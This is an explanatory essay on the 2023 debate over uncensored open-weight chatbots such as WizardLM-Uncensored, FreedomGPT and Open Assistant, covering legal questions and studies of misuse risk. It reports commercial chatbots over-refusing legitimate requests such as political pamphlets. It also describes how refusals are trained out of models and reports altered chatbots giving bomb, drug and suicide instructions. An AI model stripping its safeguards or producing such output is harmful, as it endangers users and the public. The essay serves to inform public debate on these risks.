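# The New York Times on uncensored open-source chatbots, July 2023

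## What the Times reported, and where the bomb-making claim comes from

The New York Times published the news article "Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech" on 2 July 2023 and updated it on 8 July. Stuart A. Thompson, who covers false and misleading information for the paper, wrote about chatbots that independent programmers and volunteers had put online without many of the limits that OpenAI places on ChatGPT or that Google placed on Bard, its chatbot at the time. The Times tried some of them, and the article described a dispute over whether anyone should moderate such software and who should decide.

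In March 2023, BuzzFeed News tested FreedomGPT, a chatbot from a venture capital firm, and reported that it gave instructions for building a bomb. That well-known finding does not come from the Times article, in which Thompson mentioned FreedomGPT only in passing. Another system, WizardLM-Uncensored, declined when the Times asked it how to build a bomb.

### From a leaked model to volunteer chatbots

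A chatbot like ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text. The model continues or answers a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it. What it learns in training is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers controls how people use the model, but anyone else who gets a copy can run the model at home and alter it. A model whose weights anyone may download is called open-weight. Many people say "open source" instead, but Björkegren (2026) points out in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that laboratories typically release only the weights, without the code that produced them or a clear description of the training text.

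After this first round of training, a model makes a poor assistant because it may answer a question with more questions. Developers correct this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. First, developers train the model to imitate sample conversations written by people. Next, people rank different answers to the same question, and a second model learns to score answers the way those people would. Developers then train the first model again, using the scores as its reward.

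The model learns to refuse certain requests through the same process, if the sample answers and rankings favour refusing them. Companies also add filters to catch unwanted questions and answers. The training and the filters together make up a chatbot's guardrails. The filters run on the company's servers, so a person who downloads the weights doesn't get the filters. Refusals learned in training are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to change them.

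At the start of 2023, few people outside the companies that built strong language models had the weights. OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-1 and released those of GPT-2 in stages, but it withheld them from GPT-3 onwards, and much of the industry did the same. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in several sizes. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper introducing them, reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of its size. Meta shared the code and training details, but it gave the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it had approved.

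That arrangement lasted a week. Björkegren dates the leak to 3 March. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that a member of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a file that let anyone download the model. It was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak, but defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and sent at least one takedown request on copyright grounds. The model remained available. By 8 March, Guzman (2023) was telling Fortune readers in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that anyone could now download it, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished.

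People started experimenting at once. One researcher connected LLaMA to a bot on the chat service Discord. Users asked it to rank ethnic groups and to predict the outcome of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Vice's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot*. Others worked on making the model run on cheap hardware. The programmer Willison logged three days of this work in mid-March in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. A compressed copy of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA ran on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, taking ten seconds per token (a word or piece of a word). On 13 March it ran on a recent phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later it ran on an older phone at one second per token.

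The leaked LLaMA was a raw model, not an assistant, but a team at Stanford University showed that it could be turned into one cheaply. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, began with 175 instructions and answers that people had written. They used one of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-003, to produce more in the same style until they had 52,000, for which OpenAI charged them less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost under $100. In a blind comparison with text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. Five of the students who built Alpaca judged the comparison, which covered everyday tasks such as writing emails, and the team warned that the evaluation might be too narrow. The near-tie is thin evidence that the two models were equally good, but the low cost is much harder to dispute.

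The Stanford team did not think Alpaca was ready for the public. It prohibited commercial use, partly because Meta's licence and OpenAI's terms required that, and partly because, it said, "we have not designed adequate safety measures". The team added a filter to its online demonstration and a watermark to the output, but conceded that people could get round both once they had the weights or had trained their own model. It later took the demonstration down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacy. By then it had already published the training recipe and the data, having judged that the benefit to research outweighed the risk.

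Other programmers built assistants in much the same way over the following weeks, often for little or no money. Some wanted a model that would not refuse requests, so they removed the refusals from the examples they trained it on.

### The Times article and its tests

Thompson named five systems. Besides FreedomGPT, they were WizardLM-Uncensored, which the developer Eric Hartford had made from an existing model because he wanted answers and not arguments; Open Assistant, a volunteer project; GPT4All, a small assistant for home computers; and Falcon, a model that a research institute in Abu Dhabi had trained from scratch. These have less in common than the headline suggests. Hot Air's *The "threat" of unmoderated chatbots* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Thompson used the broader phrase "uncensored and loosely moderated chatbots". The words "loosely moderated" matter because Hartford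 had set out to make a model refuse less, while Open Assistant, as its own rules show, had not.

The article also reported that Hugging Face, a company whose website is the main public library of downloadable models, hosted more than 240,000 of them at the time. The total included models for images, speech, translation and other uses, so it is a poor measure of how many uncensored chatbots existed. It does show how ordinary it had become to publish a model for anyone to download.

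The Times then tested two of the systems. WizardLM-Uncensored declined some prompts, including the one about building a bomb, but it offered ways of harming people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. ChatGPT refused similar prompts. The altered model was therefore more permissive than the commercial one, though less so than its name implies. A day after the article appeared, Hot Air, an American conservative site, wrote that some makers had removed all of the guardrails. The Times's result does not support that claim. Leaving refusals out of the training examples evidently reduced them but did not eliminate them.

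Open Assistant gave the Times a false answer about Covid-19 vaccines, an opinion on a medical complaint and a sexual story. The vaccine answer was a factual error, which a chatbot with every guardrail in place can also make. A commercial company would probably have wanted more caution with the medical opinion and the story, though reasonable people disagree about how much caution is right. Neither these three responses nor the article as a whole had much to do with weapons. In a short notice of the article, the First Amendment Coalition, an American free-speech group, summed up the fears in it as child pornography, hate and lies.

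Open Assistant's developers documented their work in detail. The German non-profit LAION started the project in 2022, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The Times put the number of volunteers at 13,500, and the project's own paper gives "over 13,500". The volunteers wrote sample conversations of the kind that other developers had bought or generated with a commercial model. Kilcher and colleagues count 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings of their quality. A small number of heavy users wrote a significant share of the material, and nearly all of the 270 people who answered a survey identified as male.

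The volunteers worked under guidelines that called for polite, helpful and "safety-aware" answers. The guidelines based their approach to risky questions on the idea of informed consent. The assistant was meant to warn people that an activity is dangerous rather than refuse whole categories of request, but to discourage or deny requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content. Volunteers also labelled messages for hate speech, sexual content and personal information, and human moderators reviewed whatever they flagged. Kilcher and colleagues reported that models trained on the conversations followed the guidelines very consistently, and that anyone deploying a model could add further filters.

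The Times's results are hard to square with that report, though they do not directly contradict it. A model can follow its guidelines most of the time and still fail on prompts that a journalist has picked because other chatbots handle them with care. The medical opinion might count as a success under rules that ranked advice with a warning above a refusal. Thompson described a quarrel among the project's volunteers over moderation, between those who wanted safety rules and those who doubted that the model should have any limits.

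### The BuzzFeed News test of FreedomGPT

FreedomGPT came out more than three months before Thompson's article. Age of AI, a venture capital firm in Austin, Texas, announced a public beta in a press release titled *Now There's an AI GPT Chatbot Without Censorship*. The firm offered a version that people could install on their own computers and use offline, so their conversations never left the machine. Relevant magazine dates the release to one week before an open letter in which technology leaders called for a pause in AI development. That letter appeared in late March, so FreedomGPT reached the public within about two weeks of Alpaca.

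In its press release, Age of AI described an open-source language model with seven billion parameters, and in its *FAQs* it named the source as "Stanford's Alpaca models". CJR's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023) is therefore mistaken in calling FreedomGPT a program based on an open-source version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had released no such version. The link to OpenAI was indirect, through the 52,000 examples that one of its models had written for the Stanford team. Age of AI put a research model that the Stanford team considered unfit for general use into a simple interface that anyone could use. Gizmodo found that the program worked normally when fully offline.

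Age of AI's claim about FreedomGPT was narrower than the word "uncensored" suggests. The firm said in the press release that FreedomGPT "does not add censorship after the fact", which means that it added no filter, not that anyone had trained refusals out of the model. The firm's own FAQs mention the model's "natural tendency" to avoid offensive statements. Age of AI did not explain this tendency, but it could well have come from the OpenAI model that wrote Alpaca's training examples. FreedomGPT and WizardLM-Uncensored were therefore called uncensored for different reasons, and a result from one is a poor guide to the other.

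Pranav Dixit tested FreedomGPT for BuzzFeed News. According to CJR, the chatbot praised Hitler, used a racial slur and wrote an opinion piece in favour of shooting homeless people in San Francisco. Tangermann's article for the technology site Futurism, *Deranged New AI Has No Guardrails Whatsoever, Proudly Praises Hitler*, credits BuzzFeed News with further findings: the bomb-making instructions, an argument that the 2020 American presidential election was rigged, a method of suicide, and a list of websites for child sexual abuse videos. Relevant gives much the same list, adds advice on cleaning up a crime scene, and attributes it all to "journalists", without saying that most of it came from one reporter's test.

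Relevant wrote that the answers took "only a little prompting". Age of AI replied to such reports that most of the questionable answers came from people trying to push the boundaries or get round the model's reluctance, and that posting the answers reflected on the person who posted them. The firm had an obvious interest in that account, but it still conceded the main point, that the chatbot produced the answers. Its founder, John Arrow, did not deny the answers either, and defended the absence of guardrails on principle.

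The two newsrooms' tests, side by side:

| System | Tester | Published | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-Uncensored | The New York Times | July 2023 | Building a bomb | Declined |
| WizardLM-Uncensored | The New York Times | July 2023 | Harming people; using drugs | Offered ways of harming people; gave detailed drug instructions |
| Open Assistant | The New York Times | July 2023 | Covid-19 vaccines; a medical complaint; a sexual story | False answer; medical opinion; wrote the story |
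| ChatGPT | The New York Times | July 2023 | Similar prompts | Refused |
| FreedomGPT | BuzzFeed News | March 2023 | Building a bomb | Gave instructions |
| FreedomGPT | BuzzFeed News | March 2023 | Hitler; homelessness; suicide; child abuse material | Complied |

Neither test shows that the dangerous answers were correct, or that a person could have used them. There is some reason to doubt FreedomGPT's answers. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca often made false statements fluently, and did so more often than the OpenAI model it learned from. For example, it named the wrong city as the capital of Tanzania. Such a model may also get a chemical procedure wrong, or it may just as well repeat a correct one from its training text. Only a specialist could tell which.

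The tests are also a poor measure of how often each chatbot refuses or answers. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can bring a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. A handful of prompts can show that an answer is possible, but not that WizardLM-Uncensored would always decline the bomb question or that FreedomGPT would always answer it.

Neither newsroom showed that anyone had acted on what these chatbots wrote. Judging the danger requires knowing the marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what search engines, books and other available tools already allow. The comparison with ChatGPT does not measure that risk, because someone who can't get an answer from ChatGPT can still use a library or a search engine.

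## The makers' case: free speech, ownership and choice

Eric Hartford started work on WizardLM-Uncensored after Microsoft laid him off in 2022. ChatGPT had dazzled him, according to Thompson's *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (2023), but he grew frustrated when it refused to answer some of his questions on ethical grounds. He released his own model in May 2023 and defended it in a blog post, *Uncensored Models*, which gave four reasons why such models should exist but also conceded some points to the other side.

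### Hartford's four arguments

Hartford began by tracing the refusals to ChatGPT. Developers had trained many open models on answers that ChatGPT had written, so the models learned its limits too. Outsiders could not see OpenAI's reasons for those limits, but judging by the results, Hartford thought the limits followed American popular culture and law, with a liberal and progressive lean. He objected that one company's values should not bind everybody, because cultures differ between countries and every country has its factions. He wrote that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all "deserve their model", and that open source lets them choose.

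He also argued that refusals get in the way of lawful work. A novelist may need characters who torture and murder, like those in *Game of Thrones*, and many chatbots won't help write them. Erotic role-play is legal whether or not other people approve of it. Hartford also defended curiosity, saying that wanting to know how to build a bomb is "completely different from actually building and using one" and that the knowledge itself is not illegal.

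Thompson quoted Hartford's argument about ownership. His toaster toasts when he wants and his car goes where he steers it, so Hartford asked why a program on his own computer should decide when to answer him. He wrote that when he asks his own model a question, he does "not want it arguing with me".

Hartford also wrote that people who build chatbots need a model that already follows instructions but has no one else's values trained into it. Training a model to follow particular values is called "alignment". Hartford wanted it to be "composable", so that each group could add its own values to a common starting point.

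He called it "unarguably a good thing" for popular, public-facing chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and wrote that spreading instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine "is not a worthy goal". In his view, people who run an uncensored model are responsible for what they do with its output, as they would be with "a knife, a car, or a lighter".

Hartford also told Thompson in their interview that nobody could stop such models, just as nobody could have stopped the printing press, though people might have delayed it by "another decade or two". This prediction does little to justify the models, because a delay of ten or twenty years would be worth having if they were dangerous.

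### Arrow, Kilcher and Weidmann

Age of AI, the firm behind FreedomGPT, relied more on privacy and free speech. It wrote in its FAQs that "AI safety cannot be achieved through censorship" and must come through transparency instead. The firm argued that if AI is to become an extension of the human psyche, nobody should have to expose their use of it to others. Its founder, John Arrow, told BuzzFeed News that using a language model should be like consulting your own brain or a close friend. He said, in remarks that Tangermann reproduces, that a refusal or a judgmental reply would have "a chilling effect on how or if you are willing to use it".

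Lawyers speak of a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech because they fear punishment. Arrow applied the phrase to asking questions, and the comparison has some merit, since someone with an embarrassing symptom or an illegal habit may well stop consulting a chatbot if they get a lecture in reply. He did not think the argument covered everyone, since he accepted guardrails on chatbots used at work or to teach children. The appeal to transparency is harder to follow, because Age of AI did not explain how transparency would prevent a harmful answer, and only the user sees what an offline program writes. The firm also had a financial interest, because it was investing on the theory that every person and organisation would need a private model.

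Yannic Kilcher, a co-founder of Open Assistant, expected "some bad actors doing bad stuff" with the chatbot but thought that "the pros outweigh the cons". He told Thompson that misinformation does harm when it is distributed, not when it is created. He said nobody would care if he kept 10,000 fake news articles on his hard drive, and that they would matter only if he got one into a reputable publication. He therefore thought platforms such as Facebook and Twitter were responsible for stopping them.

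Philipp Emanuel Weidmann makes much the same case in 2026. He develops Heretic, a program that removes refusals from open-weight models. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR published by Michigan Public, he compares a model to a search engine and treats criminal use as a consequence of models being tools. Like Hartford, he objects to the "very small set of entities" that decide what is acceptable. He also fears that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models "will lock in power structure forever".

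That fear is more political than anything in Hartford's essay, and people can share it without wanting offensive answers. A company that trains its public chatbot to refuse requests can keep an unrestricted version for itself or for a government. Altered open-weight models only partly solve this problem. According to the NPR report, open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the public would have an unrestricted model but a weaker one.

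### What "free speech" covers in these arguments

The makers use "free speech" to mean a legal right against the state, a user's control over their own tools, and a variety of viewpoints among chatbots. A person can support any one of these without the others. Hartford's essay is mostly about control and variety, and it doesn't claim that OpenAI has broken the law.

The makers' argument that people should control their own tools is strongest when the use is private. If a novelist uses an altered model at home to write a torture scene, it is hard to see whom that harms. But Hartford also published his model for anyone to download, including people who might put it behind a public website, where he himself says refusals are a good thing. He left it to them to restore the limits. Arrow's exception for children has the same weakness, since a program running offline on a family computer can't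 reliably tell who is typing.

The knife comparison holds up to a point. Like a knife, a language model has many lawful uses, and its maker usually can't tell which customer means harm. A court ruling on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, gives some support for holding a person responsible when software does damage. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had held that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Techdirt's writer observed that it is difficult to work out which person, whereas Hartford always says it is the user.

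Unlike a knife, though, a chatbot may give a method to someone who wants to hurt people but doesn't know how, which makes a manual or a teacher the closer comparison. A chatbot may also encourage its user. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, told NPR that some altered models respond to a bomb plan with bubbly enthusiasm, and he worried about the effect on people with no other social connection. The car on Hartford's list is a good example of responsibility shared by maker and user, since drivers need licences, and manufacturers must meet safety standards and can be liable for defects.

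Kilcher's distinction works for the case he chose, since a false article does little damage while it sits unread on a hard drive. But instructions for a weapon, a method of suicide or wrong medical advice can do harm even if only the person who asked for them reads them. The critics have gathered evidence on the separate question of whether such answers give a weapon-maker much real help.

Even for propaganda, creation and distribution can be hard to separate. A year before the Times article, Kilcher had trained a model on posts from the message board 4chan and used it to run ten bots there. The bots made 30,000 posts in two 24-hour periods, according to Fortune (2022), and a critic of the experiment said it would never have passed an ethics board. By Kilcher's later standard, the posting was the harmful part. But he had used one piece of software to both create the text and spread it, and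 the platform had not stopped him.

Some evidence supports Hartford's argument about variety of viewpoints. Andreas Köpf, who led the Open Assistant team, told Thompson that in early tests its safety system blocked some answers to legitimate questions. Stronger evidence came in July 2026 from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The board asked ten commercial models to write pamphlets criticising political leaders. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*, relaying the Associated Press, reports that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was a restrictive leader or government. A pamphlet against a head of state is ordinary political speech, and refusing to write one does not protect anyone from a danger such as a bomb. This pattern differs from the American progressive lean that Hartford described, but it supports his broader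 complaint that refusals can reflect political values.

If every group deserves its own model, it doesn't follow that those models should have no refusals, because many groups will want limits, only different ones. A religious school and a cancer charity would each have questions they wouldn't want a chatbot to answer freely.

Hartford's method also raises the question of who decides what counts as bias. He removed two kinds of training example, refusals and answers he considered biased. A reader commented under the essay that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but asked how anyone could identify a biased answer without bringing in their own bias. The objection is a good one, because a refusal has a recognisable form, whereas calling an answer biased takes a political judgement, which in this case Hartford made. Leaving every answer alone would not have produced a neutral model either. Age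 of AI acknowledged in its launch announcement that FreedomGPT's responses would reflect the internet text behind the model.

The argument about composability is largely about labour. Developers already had raw models such as LLaMA, which had no refusals trained into them, and Open Assistant's volunteers had shown that a group could write its own examples and use them to train in its own values. But that took thousands of volunteers, and the effort was hard to sustain. Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, noted that Kilcher closed the project in October 2023 because he could no longer justify the overhead of its infrastructure and moderation teams. A ready-made model without refusals would save a small group most of that labour, including a group with bad intentions.

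### The position in American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, not private companies, so OpenAI violates nobody's constitutional rights when ChatGPT refuses a question. The amendment can apply when an official intervenes, as Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, did in July 2025. Bailey threatened to investigate OpenAI for misleading consumers after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, treats this as an attempt at censorship. FIRE argues that engineers and users express themselves through a chatbot much as writers and directors do through their own media.

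Bailey did not sue. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that two First Amendment experts thought the companies had a strong legal position because of *NRA v. Vullo*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about a regulator who pressed insurers to stop serving a gun-rights group. If chatbot output is speech, the same protection covers companies that train their models to refuse requests. A law forcing ChatGPT to answer everything could then be challenged, as could a law banning Hartford's model for its opinions.

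Whether chatbot output is speech remains unsettled. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that it is speech, not conduct, and that the alternative is to let the government determine what answers AI may give. Users also have an interest in receiving information. A lawyer argues in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that, without protection, a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* concludes that the output is not speech. It draws on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who held that a language model strings words together by probability, without meaning to communicate anything. This describes the machine reasonably well, but it leaves out the people who train it and those who read its output.

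In the leading case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. The company's Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters. It asked the court to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, and Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words that a language model strings together are speech. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

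Conway limited this to "this stage" of the case. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to an Associated Press story on the Free Speech Center's website. So she did not rule that chatbot output lacks protection. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her treatment of the question cursory.

No higher court reviewed the ruling. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. By July, the Columbia Journalism Review was describing the case as settled out of court. The main question, whether chatbot output is protected speech,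 therefore remains open. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, points out that full First Amendment protection would defeat most negligence claims over chatbot output unless the plaintiffs could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement.

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online. Congress eventually made it a crime to teach or distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the law applies only if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The offence still appears in the recent edition of the US Code that PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842* reproduces.

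The proposal met First Amendment objections and took three Congresses to pass. In *Brandenburg*, the Supreme Court had ruled that governments may punish advocacy of crime only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The statute requires intent or knowledge, which helped answer the objections and brings it close to Hartford's own position. It does not criminalise curiosity about bombs, and it probably does not cover someone who publishes a general-purpose model for strangers without knowing what any of them plans. Someone who used the model to write instructions for a friend's attack could face prison.

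Civil liability, where victims sue for damages, is more disputed. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, start from *Rice v. Paladin*, a 1997 case about a manual for contract killers that a reader had used to kill three people. The appeals court held that the First Amendment would not protect the publisher, Paladin, if it had specifically meant to assist murder. Paladin had, unusually, conceded key facts about its intent, and in less extreme cases most courts have refused to hold publishers liable. Henderson and colleagues conclude that negligence would not make a developer liable for aiding a crime, and that even knowing in general that a model gives dangerous advice probably would not. They see more risk for people who fine-tune a model for an explicitly harmful purpose, if that purpose can be proved, and cite Kilcher's 4chan bot to show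 that such a case is realistic.

Makers of downloadable models may also lack a defence that websites have. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post. Henderson and colleagues doubt that it covers text a model composes. They add that it may not apply to a program that runs offline, though a small design change might bring one under the law. A site that hosts other people's models, such as Hugging Face, is probably protected even where the models' creators are not.

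Courts are starting to test these questions against the large companies. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI about the activist Robby Starbuck. OpenAI faces three suits in a Florida federal court over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One plaintiff, a widow who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all three suits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its arguments that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information.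 The second argument is very like the knife comparison made by Hartford, who built his own model because of the company's refusals.

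## The critics' case: misinformation, weapons and the evidence since

The critics in Thompson's article worried mostly about false and hateful content. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told him that these chatbots "can and will say anything if left to their own devices". Etzioni called the concern legitimate but offered no remedy, and asked what would be appropriate in a society that prizes free speech. Groups that track misinformation already distrusted mainstream chatbots and expected unmoderated ones to make things much worse.

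The worry about weapons came chiefly from other people that summer, most prominently at a Senate hearing three weeks later.

### Lies in bulk

Some critics told Thompson that independent developers might lack the means to fix a chatbot's problems. Volunteers usually have less money and staff than a large company, and they have less to lose because they don't have the same reputation and investors to protect. Open Assistant's record partly supports this complaint. Soon after its release in April 2023, the chatbot gave a false answer about Covid-19 vaccines that accused drug companies of not caring whether people died. By July its answers had moved closer to the medical consensus, which showed that a small project's chatbot could improve, but the burden of moderation later contributed to the project's closure.

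Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, made a more specific prediction in an MSNBC article of 6 July 2023. According to the First Amendment Coalition's summary, he said it is easy to retrain an uncensored chatbot to tell a particular story, which it can repeat in endless variations that sound like real people. He thought campaigns that once produced thousands of lies a day could produce billions.

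Two witnesses at the Senate hearing made similar points (Hendrix, 2023, in *Transcript*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that training a large model costs about $100 million, but that anyone who has a released one can tune it very cheaply to behave like an internet troll. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that someone could give a system everything a person had posted online, ask for a disinformation campaign aimed at that person, and do the same for a million others "before lunch".

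Kilcher's reply, that fake news does harm only when someone distributes it, is weaker against these versions of the worry. Platforms can spot a crude campaign because many accounts post the same text, but a model that rewords every message removes that clue. Still, Marcus's "billions" is a guess about output, not about how many people would read the lies, let alone believe them.

Propagandists don't need an uncensored model either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that influence operations were among the misuse the company found on Claude, its closed chatbot, and that state propaganda institutions were among those responsible for the misuse.

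### The Senate hearing of July 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing on 25 July 2023. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, testified alongside Russell and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei wrote that some steps in using biology to do harm require knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply that knowledge, and found that the models of the time could fill in some of the harder steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. He listed ways a malicious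 person might get such a model, including repurposing an open model if a powerful enough one became available.

He called the direction in which open models were heading very dangerous, but he was much less worried about those that already existed. In the official U.S. Senate record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he calls their risks "relatively limited" and says that the benefits of small and medium-sized models may outweigh the drawbacks. That judgement would cover all five systems in the Times article.

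Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, argued that AI lowers the barrier to research that can be used for good or harm. A system trained on molecular biology can help design medicines, but also biological or chemical weapons. He accepted that people could do such things before AI, but said that more non-experts could now attempt them. As an example, he said laypeople had coaxed GPT-4, a closed model with guardrails, into giving advice on dangerous pathogens. At the hearing, he added that as open systems improve, people will be able to misuse them without strong expertise or much computing power.

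Together, the two testimonies make a fairly simple argument. Few people can cause mass death, because it takes specialist knowledge, and very few of those who have that knowledge want to use it that way. A language model can pass on some of it and, unlike a book, can rephrase a step the user hasn't understood or suggest why an attempt failed. As Amodei told the senators, a company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse, watch for suspicious use and cut off a customer. Someone who runs an altered model at home gets no refusal, and nobody else sees the conversation. More people could then cause mass death, with less chance that anyone would notice them preparing.

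Anthropic understandably gave the senators only an outline of its study, so outsiders could not check it. The company also sells access to a closed model and would benefit from rules that made open models harder to release. Bengio had no such product, and told the senators that he had been a "staunch advocate of open source" throughout his scientific career.

### Explosives and biological weapons

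The argument is weaker for explosives than for biological weapons. Bomb recipes were online long before chatbots, as the Oklahoma City case showed, so a chatbot that repeats one adds little to what a determined person could already find. It might save time or adapt the recipe to a particular plan, but lack of a recipe was probably never what held most people back.

Biological weapons are harder to make, in large part because they require tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in a laboratory and struggle to write down. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the skills to assemble an influenza virus. They are a tiny share of humanity, and most of them work in institutions where colleagues would see what they were doing.

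Tacit knowledge is a reason to doubt that a chatbot could make a novice dangerous, since a program that only writes text can't provide hands-on training. It is also why the stakes would be so high if a chatbot's patient tutoring could replace even part of that training. Unlike the damage from a bomb, a contagious disease spreads. Covid-19 spread around the world in weeks, as Gopal and colleagues note, and vaccines and treatments took more than a year.

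### Marginal risk

The main reply to the critics is that they overlooked marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made this the standard for judging open-weight models, and compared them with closed models and older technologies such as web search.

The team looked at studies of seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most did not clearly assess the marginal risk. Researchers had typically shown that a model could produce something harmful but had not checked what people could do without it. In some areas the team thought the added risk was low. For example, automated tools for finding software flaws had existed for years, and society had experience dealing with them.

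Kapoor and colleagues, 25 authors in all, included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, companies with an interest in open models or open software. Their criticism of the earlier studies is still sound, and anyone can check it by looking for a comparison group in those studies. But missing evidence doesn't show that the risk of biological misuse was small, and they wrote that the risk would change as models and society's defences did.

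The estimated risk of an altered model also depends on what it is compared with. The model may help much more than a web search, but little more than a closed chatbot whose refusals people can bypass with prompts. And if developers compare each new open model only with the open models already in circulation, every release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing.

### Three attempts to measure the danger

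The experiment by Gopal and colleagues in October 2023 was among the first to test an uncensored model on this question with human participants. They recruited 17 people from the Boston area, ranging from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, though none specialised in virology. The participants had one to three hours to work out how to obtain a historical influenza virus. The team chose a virus to which most people now have some immunity, so that any leaked information would be less dangerous.

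Each participant questioned two versions of the largest, 70-billion-parameter model of Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA. The "Base" version had Meta's safety training. Other developers had already altered the "Spicy" version to answer everything, at a cost of about $200. The team estimated that training the original cost several million dollars. The team trained the Spicy version further on virology papers, but this did not noticeably improve it.

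The instructions told participants to state openly that they were planning an attack, and 11 of the 17 followed this closely. Giving a present-day model such blatant requests was meant to simulate a future model with perfect safeguards, which would refuse any request of this kind. The Base version almost always refused, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics. All but one participant found the Spicy version much more helpful.

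None of the participants gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close. Both versions invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of time. The researchers reported that the altered model could take a user through the most accessible route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. That condition is significant because people who can spot errors in virology have the least need for a chatbot.

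The study had no comparison group that used only the internet, and participants could search the web throughout, so nobody can tell how much of their progress came from the model. Gopal and colleagues answered that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere, only that a model makes it quicker to find and easier to understand. They may be right, but they would have needed a comparison group to measure how much quicker and easier. The participants also did no laboratory work, so the experiment could not test tacit skill.

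The experiment is good evidence that a released model's safety training offers little protection against someone who wants to remove it. The team's larger conclusion, that future open models will spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses, is an extrapolation. They conceded that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet dangerous enough for open release to do more harm than good.

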